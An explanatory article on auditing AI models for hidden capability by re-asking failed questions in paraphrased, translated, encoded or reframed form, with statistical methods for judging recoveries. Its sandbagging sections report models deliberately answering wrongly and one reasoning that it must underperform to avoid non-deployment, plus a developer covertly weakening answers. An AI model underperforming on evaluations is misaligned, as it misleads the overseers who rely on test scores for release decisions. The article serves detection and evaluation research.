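# Recovery of AI performance under paraphrase, translation, encoding and domain reframing

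## Why auditors ask a failed question again in another form

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors test what these models can do with capability evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks, usually with known answers, scored by counting successes. Some evaluations cover abilities that could cause harm, such as expertise in biology or in breaking into computer systems, and the results inform decisions about release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic, warns that a developer who underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards.

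A low score is hard to interpret. If a model does well on physics and chemistry but badly on one area of cell biology, it may lack the knowledge, or something in its training, the software around it or the way the questions are asked may be keeping it from giving answers it knows. An easy way to investigate is to ask the same questions again in other words, in another language, in a simple code or in the terms of another field.

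A paraphrase, translation, encoding or domain reframing is a *transformation* if it is meant to keep the correct answer the same. A *recovery* is a rise in correct answers when the auditor asks the same questions after a transformation. The *suspect topic* is the one with the unexplained low score, and the *control topic* is a comparable topic without such a score.

### One problem in five forms

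A school problem about growth shows all four transformations.

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | A culture of 500 cells doubles every 3 hours. How many cells are there after 12 hours? |
| Paraphrase | A dish starts with 500 cells, and every 3 hours their number becomes twice what it was. What is the count at the end of 12 hours? |
| Translation (French) | Une culture de 500 cellules double toutes les 3 heures. Combien y a-t-il de cellules après 12 heures ? |
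| Encoding | B dvmuvsf pg 500 dfmmt epvcmft fwfsz 3 ipvst. Ipx nboz dfmmt bsf uifsf bgufs 12 ipvst? |
| Domain reframing | A bank balance of 500 euros doubles every 3 years. How many euros are in the account after 12 years? |

The culture doubles every three hours, so it doubles four times in twelve hours, and the answer in every row is 500 × 2⁴ = 8,000. The encoded version moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet and leaves the digits unchanged.

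The paraphrase requires no new skill from the model, but the French version requires knowledge of French, and the encoded version requires decoding before any arithmetic can start. An auditor therefore learns little from a failure on the encoded question, because the code may have been the obstacle, and learns more from a success.

The bank version works only because the original question already states the doubling time, the one biological fact it needs. If the original had named a bacterial species and left the model to recall its doubling time, the bank version would have had to state that figure, which would have revealed the fact being tested.

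### What it means to have a capability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. If a working prompt exists but the auditor does not know it, the capability is hidden from them.

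Under this definition, one successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability. Proving that a model lacks one is very hard, because even after a hundred prompts have failed, the next might work.

Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who misunderstands the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she grasps that other people can hold false beliefs. Language models can fail for similar reasons, such as the format of a prompt or limits on the form of the answer.

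*Capability* can also have a stricter sense. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where m scores the model M on a query q put with a prompt p, the average runs over a whole range of queries and prompts, and τ is a baseline. Performance must stay significantly above that baseline and hold up under minor changes of wording. A model that solves the cell problem in one phrasing and fails it in a near-identical one would not qualify. The paper calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need training to acquire it. The stricter sense suits somebody who wants to rely on the model for laboratory arithmetic. For an auditor worried about misuse, the definition by Greenblatt and colleagues fits better, since a determined user needs only one prompt that works.

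*Elicitation* is any technique for getting a model to show its full ability. Auditors can write better prompts, add worked examples, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning is powerful, but *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, a post by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, acknowledges that it can be unclear whether the training drew out a capability or taught it. Transforming the question avoids this problem because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so whatever appears in the answer was already in either the model or the question.

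The basic argument for the method is that changing a question's form cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. If a model fails a question but correctly answers a transformed version that requires the same knowledge and contains no extra help, and luck does not explain the improvement, then the model already had the knowledge when it failed.

### What can keep a right answer from appearing

The most visible obstacle is *refusal*, in which a model openly declines to answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by whether the model presents the request as something it should not do or something it cannot do. The "cannot" kind can mislead an auditor, because a claim of inability does not show that the model lacks the ability. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified each response by what it delivered, ignoring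 what it announced, because the two often differ. A model may announce a refusal and then answer, or agree to answer and then not do so.

A *soft refusal* is a vague, partial or evasive answer given instead of an open refusal. It is harder to spot because a graded test counts it as a wrong answer, which looks like ignorance, whereas an open refusal is visible in the transcript. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of how 14 models describe political figures. They had no independent list of what a complete answer should contain, so they compared each answer with what most of the models mentioned and counted missing items as omissions. These omissions could come from ignorance as easily as from evasion.

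A *safety classifier* is a separate system that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or diverts some of them, so the model under test may never answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that the system sends flagged requests to a less capable model. The cell-culture problem is harmless but might well have set off that early classifier, and an auditor who missed the notice of the switch would have scored the wrong model. Anthropic reports that an update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that, in the programming interface, a classifier block and the model's own refusal both appear under the label "refusal". A second field identifies the classifier, so an auditor has to record that field too.

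*Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for training that leaves a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. They argue that much of what researchers call unlearning only suppresses certain outputs, and they cite several earlier studies in which simple changes to the input, including paraphrase and translation, often brought back "forgotten" content.

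### Sandbagging

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al.) defines *sandbagging* as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. A model underperforms when it shows significantly less than its actual capability, which the paper defines as the best it can achieve with the best elicitation techniques currently available. The definition covers only evaluations, not everyday use. Underperformance is strategic when the developer or the AI system itself expects to benefit from it.

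The post illustrates the difference with an invented company. In one case, the company knows which persuasion test a regulator will use and fine-tunes its model to do badly on it, which is developer sandbagging. In another, the model has goals of its own and makes deliberate mistakes so that nobody modifies it, which is AI system sandbagging. In a third, the model does badly on a well-known test because its training data accidentally included transcripts of weaker models' answers. A little fine-tuning would probably correct the poor performance, but it is not sandbagging because nobody intended it.

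A reader of the LessWrong copy of *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* objected that the regulator case and the transcript case might be the same from the model's side, with the same mechanism and technical remedy. This is a good objection for an auditor who only wants the true score, but the motive matters for deciding what to do next. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that sandbagging could point to other deceptive behaviour in the same model, whereas a contaminated training set gives no reason to expect such behaviour.

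Models can underperform selectively, as two studies described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) show. In one, van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, and answered correctly under control instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers ordered the behaviour in the first study and planted the incentive in the second, neither shows how often a model would do this unprompted. To sandbag only on tests, a model also needs an *evaluation cue*, a feature of the input from which it can tell that it is being tested, such as a familiar multiple-choice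 layout.

A developer may deliberately weaken a model's answers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the company disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would, without telling the user, give deliberately less effective answers to requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism from researchers, it apologised and replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to another model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing by users.

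Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls the episode "deliberately triggered sandbagging". Under the stricter definition it is a borderline case, because Anthropic aimed the measure at ordinary use, not a test. Still, an auditor who tested that topic through the public product could have recorded a low score with no refusal in the transcript.

The neutral term for all such cases is *conditional underperformance*: the model scores worse under some input conditions than it can, whatever the reason.

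### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers cannot be sure whether an ordinary model's low score hides knowledge, so they cannot check whether a detection method got the right answer. They therefore build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour. The usual one here is the *password-locked model*, which underperforms unless the input contains a set string or format. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to give a strong model's answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent.

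Taylor and colleagues required each of their underperforming models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. They also required the password to give no information about how to solve the task, a condition a fair transformation must also meet. Password-locking is a stand-in for sandbagging, because a password-locked model follows a trained rule and need not have any aim.

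### From returned answers to a strategy

Suppose that a model solves 30 of 100 cell-growth problems as written and 80 of the same 100 when the auditor recasts them as bank problems. It is tempting to conclude that the model was sandbagging. That conclusion rests on four separate claims:

1. Correct answers came back.
2. The knowledge was there all along.
3. Something had held it back.
4. That something was strategic.

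To show that asking a question in another form recovered correct answers, the auditor has to rule out chance. Models choose their words with some randomness, so scores vary from run to run. An auditor who tries twenty rewordings and reports only the best one will also see an apparent improvement even if rewording has no real effect. Statistical tests can account for both problems.

A real rise in score does not prove that the model already had the knowledge, because the new version may have been easier or contained a hint. For example, if the original question requires dividing 12 by 3 to find the number of doublings, a paraphrase that mentions "four doublings" gives away that step. The auditor has to check the transformed questions for such changes, and no statistical test on the scores can replace that check.

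Even a model that had the knowledge all along may have failed simply because the original questions were ambiguous, or because it has seen more sums about money and handles them better. As a control, the auditor takes growth problems from a field not under suspicion, such as the spread of duckweed on a pond, and recasts them as bank problems in the same way. If those scores rise just as much, the original failures probably came from the format or from a general weakness with such problems. If only the cell biology scores rise, this suggests that something specific to that topic had kept the model from giving correct answers.

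Scores alone do not show that underperformance is strategic, because that is a claim about purpose. Refusal training, a safety classifier or shallow unlearning can all lower a score on one topic without anybody intending to fool a test. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer who trains a model to stop refusing openly may end up with hidden underperformance instead. Van der Weij and colleagues concede that it may be hard to demonstrate what a developer or a model believed while underperforming, and Noels and colleagues dropped intent from their working definition of censorship because they often could not assess it. An auditor can still test whether safeguards explain the gap by running the same questions on a *safeguard-free version*, the same model without refusal training or with its classifiers switched off. If the cell-biology score is normal there, the safeguards are the most likely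 cause.

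## Measuring a recovery

To measure a recovery, an auditor puts the same questions to the same model in two forms and counts how many results change in each direction. Most errors come from choices made before this count, such as which questions to include, how many versions to try and how to count refusals. The auditor should settle these choices before seeing any of the model's answers, which is called preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. NAAIMES brings together nine countries and the European Union.

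### Choosing and transforming the questions

The auditor picks questions on the suspect topic and on a control topic, ideally at random from a larger pool. The auditor has to use some of them for practice, because nobody knows in advance which style of paraphrase or which code will work. NAAIMES recommends three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for a first look, a tuning set for trying out variations, and an evaluation set for the final result. As a rough guide, 70–80% of the questions go in the tuning set and 20–30% in the evaluation set. According to the same guidance, tuning on the evaluation set is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

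Another language model can write the transformed versions if its instructions are strict. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) told a model to paraphrase problems without changing any number, adding or removing any condition, or asking for a different final quantity. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and repeated the request until they matched. On the cell-culture problem, this check would catch a change from 500 cells to 5,000, but not from "doubles" to "triples".

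The model that rewrites the questions may refuse some of them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions. The model declined 31, typically because explicit language or other content set off its safety training. The study excluded those questions, which hardly matters in a set of that size. In an audit, though, refusals could cluster in the suspect topic and remove the questions of most interest, so a person should rewrite those.

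### Checking that the question is still the same

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how small changes to prompts affect benchmark scores. They counted a change as meaning-preserving if it left the expected answer the same and removed no information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and type of change, and three experts labelled a further 35 for the riskiest types, such as deleted or merged words. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

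That criterion is too loose for an auditor, because a paraphrase that reveals the "four doublings" would meet it. The auditor also has to rule out added hints.

Human checkers work better with a list of specific faults. Native speakers checking paraphrases for *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) were told to reject any that flipped a negation, changed a number or name, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, or shifted from "may" to "must", but not to reject one for a difference in style. When a paraphrase failed, the checker wrote a corrected version and the researchers flagged it as corrected, so no question was dropped. An auditor should do the same, because discarding the questions that are hardest to rewrite changes the mix of questions in the test.

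Back-translation is a common first check on a translation. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the French version back into English, and the auditor compares the two English texts. If "doubles every 3 hours" comes back as "grows by 3 every hour", at least one of the translators made an error. But two errors can cancel out, and a clumsy French sentence can come back as good English, so a fluent French reader should still check the French version.

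Language models can also rate translations, but some are stricter than others. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) had three models score 500 translated documents from 1 to 5 for meaning, fluency and completeness, and one model's scores were about half a point lower than the others'. High average scores suggest that a large body of text is well translated overall, but individual questions may still be flawed, so an audit needs a verdict on each item.

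Even a faithful rewrite may be easier than the original. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by a language model did little harm to most models' scores and occasionally raised those of open-weight models. They suggest that a model may standardise the language when it rewrites a question, which could make it easier for another model. A human reader would probably not notice this.

To check whether rewording makes the questions easier, evaluators can give both versions of every question to a reference model that is not suspected of hiding knowledge. If its score on the suspect topic rises by 15 points, the new wording is probably easier, and a similar rise in the suspect model's score can be explained without hidden knowledge. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, the team looking for sandbagging had a weaker reference model that it knew to be benign.

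With many reference models, an auditor can estimate the difficulty of each version. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply a standard method from human testing to as many as 192 language models. It gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A transformed question with a lower b than its original has become easier. Even with 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add statistical constraints to keep their estimates stable. An auditor with three or four reference models should simply compare their average scores on the two forms.

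### Running and scoring both forms

Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always pick the likeliest next word, but some variation between runs remains. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that tiny rounding errors make answers depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, and acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of wording from randomness. An auditor should run both forms several times with identical settings, mixing the order so that a change in the service partway through affects both equally.

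*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of the Llama model, ten times each, and found 425 questions on which the success rate had changed by more than random variation would explain. A comparison of single runs at temperature zero missed 179 of these (42%). Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Cacioli compared model versions, but the same noise affects comparisons between wordings. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability.

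More runs help only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Suppose that a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with running each question once, two runs cut the variance of its average score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

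*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An auditor who claims that a model does better on 200 specific cell biology questions when they are in French needs to account only for variation between runs. If the auditor claims the same about cell biology questions in general, the margin of error is wider because it must also account for chance in which 200 questions were selected.

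Results from repeated runs or paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so 200 questions run five times, or paraphrased five ways, do not give 1,000 independent observations. In Miller's example from MGSM, a test of school maths problems in several languages, treating each translation as a separate question gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while the correct calculation, which groups the translations of each problem, gave 1.62. The simplest solution is to average all the results for each question first. Another is to resample whole questions when estimating the error, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with its paraphrases.

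Each answer is labeled correct, wrong or refused. NAAIMES suggests searching transcripts for typical refusal phrases and using a language model to scan for subtler cases, then comparing the scanner's labels with human ones on a representative sample. People should also read some of the failed answers, because a soft refusal may contain none of the usual phrases.

### Comparing the answers item by item

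Suppose that an auditor puts 200 cell-biology questions to a model once in each form, and the number of correct answers rises from 80 to 124. The results for individual questions look like this, with refusals counted for now as not correct:

| | Transformed: correct | Transformed: not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original: correct | 68 | 12 |
| Original: not correct | 56 | 64 |

On 132 questions the result stayed the same. Of the other 68, 56 turned right and 12 turned wrong. If the transformation had no effect, a question whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the auditor would expect about 34 each way. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the actual split departs from that:

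(56 − 12)² / (56 + 12) = 1,936 / 68 ≈ 28.5.

When there is no real effect, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and reaches 28.5 less than once in a million trials.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few results change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to an exact calculation below 25 changed results, treating each as a fair coin toss. If 9 questions turn right and 2 turn wrong, the approximation gives a probability of about 3.5%, under the usual 5% threshold, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction is about 6.5%. An auditor may use half of that, about 3.3%, only if they decided before seeing the data to look only for improvements.

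A rise in score is more convincing when fewer answers changed to produce it. Besides the 10-point gain, Taylor and colleagues required the improvement in their password-locked models to be significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test with 100 questions. If 15 answers change from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the score rises by 10 points and the test statistic is 5.0, which passes. If 30 change from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the rise is the same, but the statistic is only 2.0 and the result could easily be chance.

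The auditor should also report the size of the effect with a margin of error. In the cell-biology example, the score rises 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14.5 to 29.5. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would widen the interval to about 12.4 to 31.6. Pairing helps more when fewer answers change. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when scores are near 50% and about 10% of results change, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

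McNemar's test takes one result per question in each form. With several runs per question, the auditor can instead calculate each question's success rate in both forms, subtract one from the other and average the differences. The standard error is √(Var(d)/n), where d is the difference for a single question and n is the number of questions.

It is worth calculating beforehand how many questions the study needs. Under Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's power, an auditor who expects about a third of results to change would need roughly 210 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point rise. With 100 questions, the chance is a little over half.

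### Subtracting the change on the control topic

A significant rise in the score on the suspect topic may mean that the transformation helps the model on every topic. Taylor and colleagues found that one of their elicitation methods, training on a single worked example, sometimes raised the scores of benign models too. The auditor therefore subtracts the change on the control topic from the change on the suspect topic. The result is called the *difference in differences*.

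| | Original | Transformed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect topic | 40% | 62% | +22 points |
| Control topic | 71% | 69% | −2 points |
| Difference in differences | | | 24 points |

The suspect topic rose 22 points and the control topic fell 2, so the change specific to the suspect topic is 22 − (−2) = 24 points. This figure is less precise than the 22-point rise because it combines the uncertainty of two measurements. If the control topic also has 200 questions, of which 14 change from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 33 points.

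The method assumes that the transformation would have changed both scores by the same number of points if nothing special were holding back performance on the suspect topic. This is doubtful when the starting scores are far apart. If a transformation let a model solve a third of the questions it used to fail, whatever the subject, the suspect topic would rise from 40% to 60% and the control topic from 71% to about 81%. The difference in differences would be about 10 points, even though the transformation had no effect specific to the suspect topic. This effect cannot explain the example in the table, where the control score fell slightly, but it could explain a smaller gap.

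Harder control questions, on which the model starts nearer to 40%, reduce the problem. The auditor should choose them based on how other models perform, because picking questions that the suspect model got wrong would introduce another error. The same error is easy to make when choosing questions on the suspect topic.

### Second tries at failed questions

Transforming only the questions a model failed can overstate recovery. If a model fails 75 of 100 questions, some of those failures are due to chance, and the model would likely answer some of the 75 correctly on a second attempt even if they weren't transformed. Testing only those 75 saves effort, since there is nothing to recover on the other 25, but it counts these chance improvements as recovery.

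A model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25 of 100 questions right. If an auditor rewrites the 75 questions it failed and asks them again, the model will get about 19 right, and the auditor may report that the model recovered a quarter of the lost answers. If the auditor had also repeated the 25 questions the model first got right, the model would have failed about 19 of them, and the total would have stayed at about 25. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

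Measuring only the items a model originally missed can hide losses on the items it originally answered correctly. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tested a small language model before and after rounds of further training. After the first round, on a fresh exam of 2,340 items, the model's success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on items it had originally missed and fell by 37.1 points on items it had originally answered correctly. Because the model had answered only 8.3% of the items correctly at the start, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain was 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero.

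*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reports the reverse pattern in a benchmark that tests AI systems with and without an added "skill". Cases chosen for high success without the skill appeared to lose 16.1 points when it was added. On trials not used to choose the cases, the loss was 0.5 points.

The best protection is to ask every question in both forms. If the budget only covers retesting the failures, the auditor should ask those questions again in both forms and compare those two scores. The guesser would get about 25% right both times, and the apparent recovery would disappear.

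Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they add work without helping to detect a difference. The auditor can follow this advice and still keep the failures and successes together by dropping questions that nearly all the reference models get right, but should not use the suspect model's first answers to decide which questions to count.

### The best of many versions

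An auditor may write eight versions of each question and count the question as recovered if the model gets any version right. A model that guesses at random, with a 75% chance of failing each version, has a 1 − 0.75⁸ chance of getting at least one right, or about 90%. It would therefore appear to have recovered about 90% of the questions without any knowledge of the answers.

The best of several attempts, often called pass@k, is a reasonable measure when a user can check the answers, since that user needs only one success. NAAIMES points out that it measures something different from the average success rate. The auditor must not compare eight attempts at the transformed question with one attempt at the original. With eight attempts at each, the guesser scores about 90% on both and shows no recovery. Lucky guesses are much rarer on questions without answer options, so a single correct answer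 there is stronger evidence of ability.

The same inflation occurs when an auditor tries many transformations on the whole set and reports the best. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average when there is no effect. The chance of at least one is about 64%.

Testing on fresh questions solves this problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that try many versions of their instructions and keep the one that scores best. Scoring the first and final versions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took about a tenth of the resources used for the search. An auditor can likewise pick the most promising transformation on the tuning set and test only that one on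 the evaluation set.

An auditor who reports several transformations needs a stricter threshold. Suppose paraphrase, translation, encoding and domain reframing give p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0125, and only paraphrase passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Paraphrase and translation pass under Holm's method. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows a small expected share of false positives among the results that pass, and encoding would pass too.

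Bonferroni and Holm suit an audit in which one false alarm would be a serious problem, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for leads. Whichever method the auditor uses, it should cover every comparison made, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does by default when it compares several models. The plan written before the study should also state how the tests will be grouped, because the grouping can change the conclusions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a test for sycophancy, the conclusion about one result changed with how the researchers grouped their tests for Holm's method.

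### Refusals that turn into answers

A model can also gain correct answers without becoming any more accurate on the questions it is willing to answer. Take 100 questions with these results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy over all questions | Accuracy over answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Transformed | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy over all questions doubles because the model stops refusing, while accuracy over answered questions stays at 60%. If the 50 questions that the model answered the first time keep their results, 30 formerly refused questions are now answered correctly and no correct answer becomes wrong, so McNemar's statistic is 30. The rise in correct answers is real and highly significant, but it is not evidence that the model had been answering wrongly on purpose. The auditor can confirm this by repeating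 the comparison on only the 50 questions that the model answered in both forms, where nothing changed.

Accuracy over answered questions can mislead by itself, because a model that declines the questions it finds hardest will look very accurate on the rest. If a model goes from 40 correct, 10 wrong and 50 refused to 55 correct and 45 wrong, its accuracy over answered questions falls from 80% to 55%, even though it gives 15 more correct answers. The auditor should therefore publish the number of correct, wrong and refused answers for both forms and both topics.

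This works only if the labels are right. Suppose the 50 refusals in the table were soft refusals and an automatic grader marked them all as wrong. The first row would then show 30 correct, 70 wrong and none refused. Accuracy over answered questions would appear to double along with the other measures, and a change in the model's willingness to answer would look the same as the recovery of knowledge that wrong answers had hidden.

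## Paraphrase and changes of format

Ordinary models change their answers when the wording changes, and sometimes when nothing changes at all. A higher score on a paraphrase therefore doesn't by itself show that a model was hiding knowledge, even though the paraphrase requires no new skill. Before interpreting a recovery, the auditor needs to know how large these changes are in honest models.

### Repeating the identical question

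In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times in exactly the same words. They tested 23 small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and three medium ones, with 50 to 80 billion. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam with five options each. A model counted as consistent on a question if it picked the same option at least nine times out of ten, whether or not it was correct.

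Most of the small models were consistent on about 50% to 85% of questions. The medium models, which took only the general-knowledge test, reached 96% to 99% at their best temperature. Higher temperatures made answers less consistent. Llama-3-8B, for example, was consistent on 53% of the general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 11% at 1.0.

For an auditor, the wrong answers matter most. The table gives them as a share of all MMLU-Redux questions.

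| Model | Temperature | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 10% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 22% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.0 | 10% | 7% |

When Llama-3-8B gets a question wrong, its answer usually varies between options. The two larger models nearly always repeat the same wrong answer at low temperature, but at a temperature of 1.0 about two fifths of the Qwen model's wrong answers are also unstable.

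The MedQA results show that, even among small models, ignorance can produce either inconsistent answers or consistently wrong ones. The first-generation Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 20%, the rate expected from blind guessing among five options, and was consistent on only a fifth of the questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 32% and was consistently wrong on 54% of the questions.

Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the medium models may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Their experiment also never changed the wording, so it measures only randomness.

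### Changing the wording

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews early studies that found very large effects from wording and layout. Sclar and colleagues found performance gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that meant the same thing but differed in formatting, such as capital letters, spaces or separators. Mizrahi and colleagues ran more than 6.5 million test instances on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing changed the models' scores and ranking. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. According to the review, ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raises average scores but removes little of this sensitivity.

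Those figures are extremes from older models. Romanou and colleagues, whose checks on meaning are described above, also tested two commercial models from 2025. The next table shows how many points each model lost between the original wording and the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrase | Typos and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt |
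|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 |

A fluent paraphrase barely changes most models' scores, while typos and similar changes lower every model's score by several points. Only GPT-5 drops noticeably under paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with very little internal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use.

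An auditor is looking for rises in score rather than falls. The same results show how much the best style of paraphrase raised each model's score above its score on the original wording. The gain was about 2.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 points for the 8-billion version, but under 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. A rise of two or three points after a machine paraphrase is therefore normal in an honest model, while a rise of 22 points, as in the earlier cell-biology example, would be highly unusual. These figures are averages over six benchmarks, which hide larger swings on individual topics, so the auditor still needs a control topic.

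A stable average can also hide many changes on individual questions. Romanou and colleagues measure these by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)],

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, D is the question and P is the version of it. The first part is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The second is large when the same question comes out right in some versions and wrong in others. Suppose that two models each score 50% on every version of a test. One gets the same half of the questions right every time, so all its variation is in the first part. The other gets every question right in half of the versions, so all its variation is in the second. A table of average scores would show no difference between them.

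The second part made up about half of the total in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These shares include ordinary randomness and cover typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases.

An auditor can turn such a share into an expected number of changed answers, because the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question give different results is twice the variation that comes from the version. A model with 90% accuracy has a total variation of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a quarter of that comes from the version, two versions will disagree on about 4.5% of questions. For a model with 70% accuracy and a share of one half, they will disagree on about 21%. An honest model can therefore produce many changed results for McNemar's test.

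Asking the model to reason step by step helps only a little. In Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by the most damaging word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. Combining changes can do much more harm than making one at a time. Some pairs reduced the small Qwen3-8B model's performance on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, by up to about 45%. An auditor who paraphrases a question and also changes its layout may therefore make the question harder and miss a recovery that the paraphrase alone would have produced.

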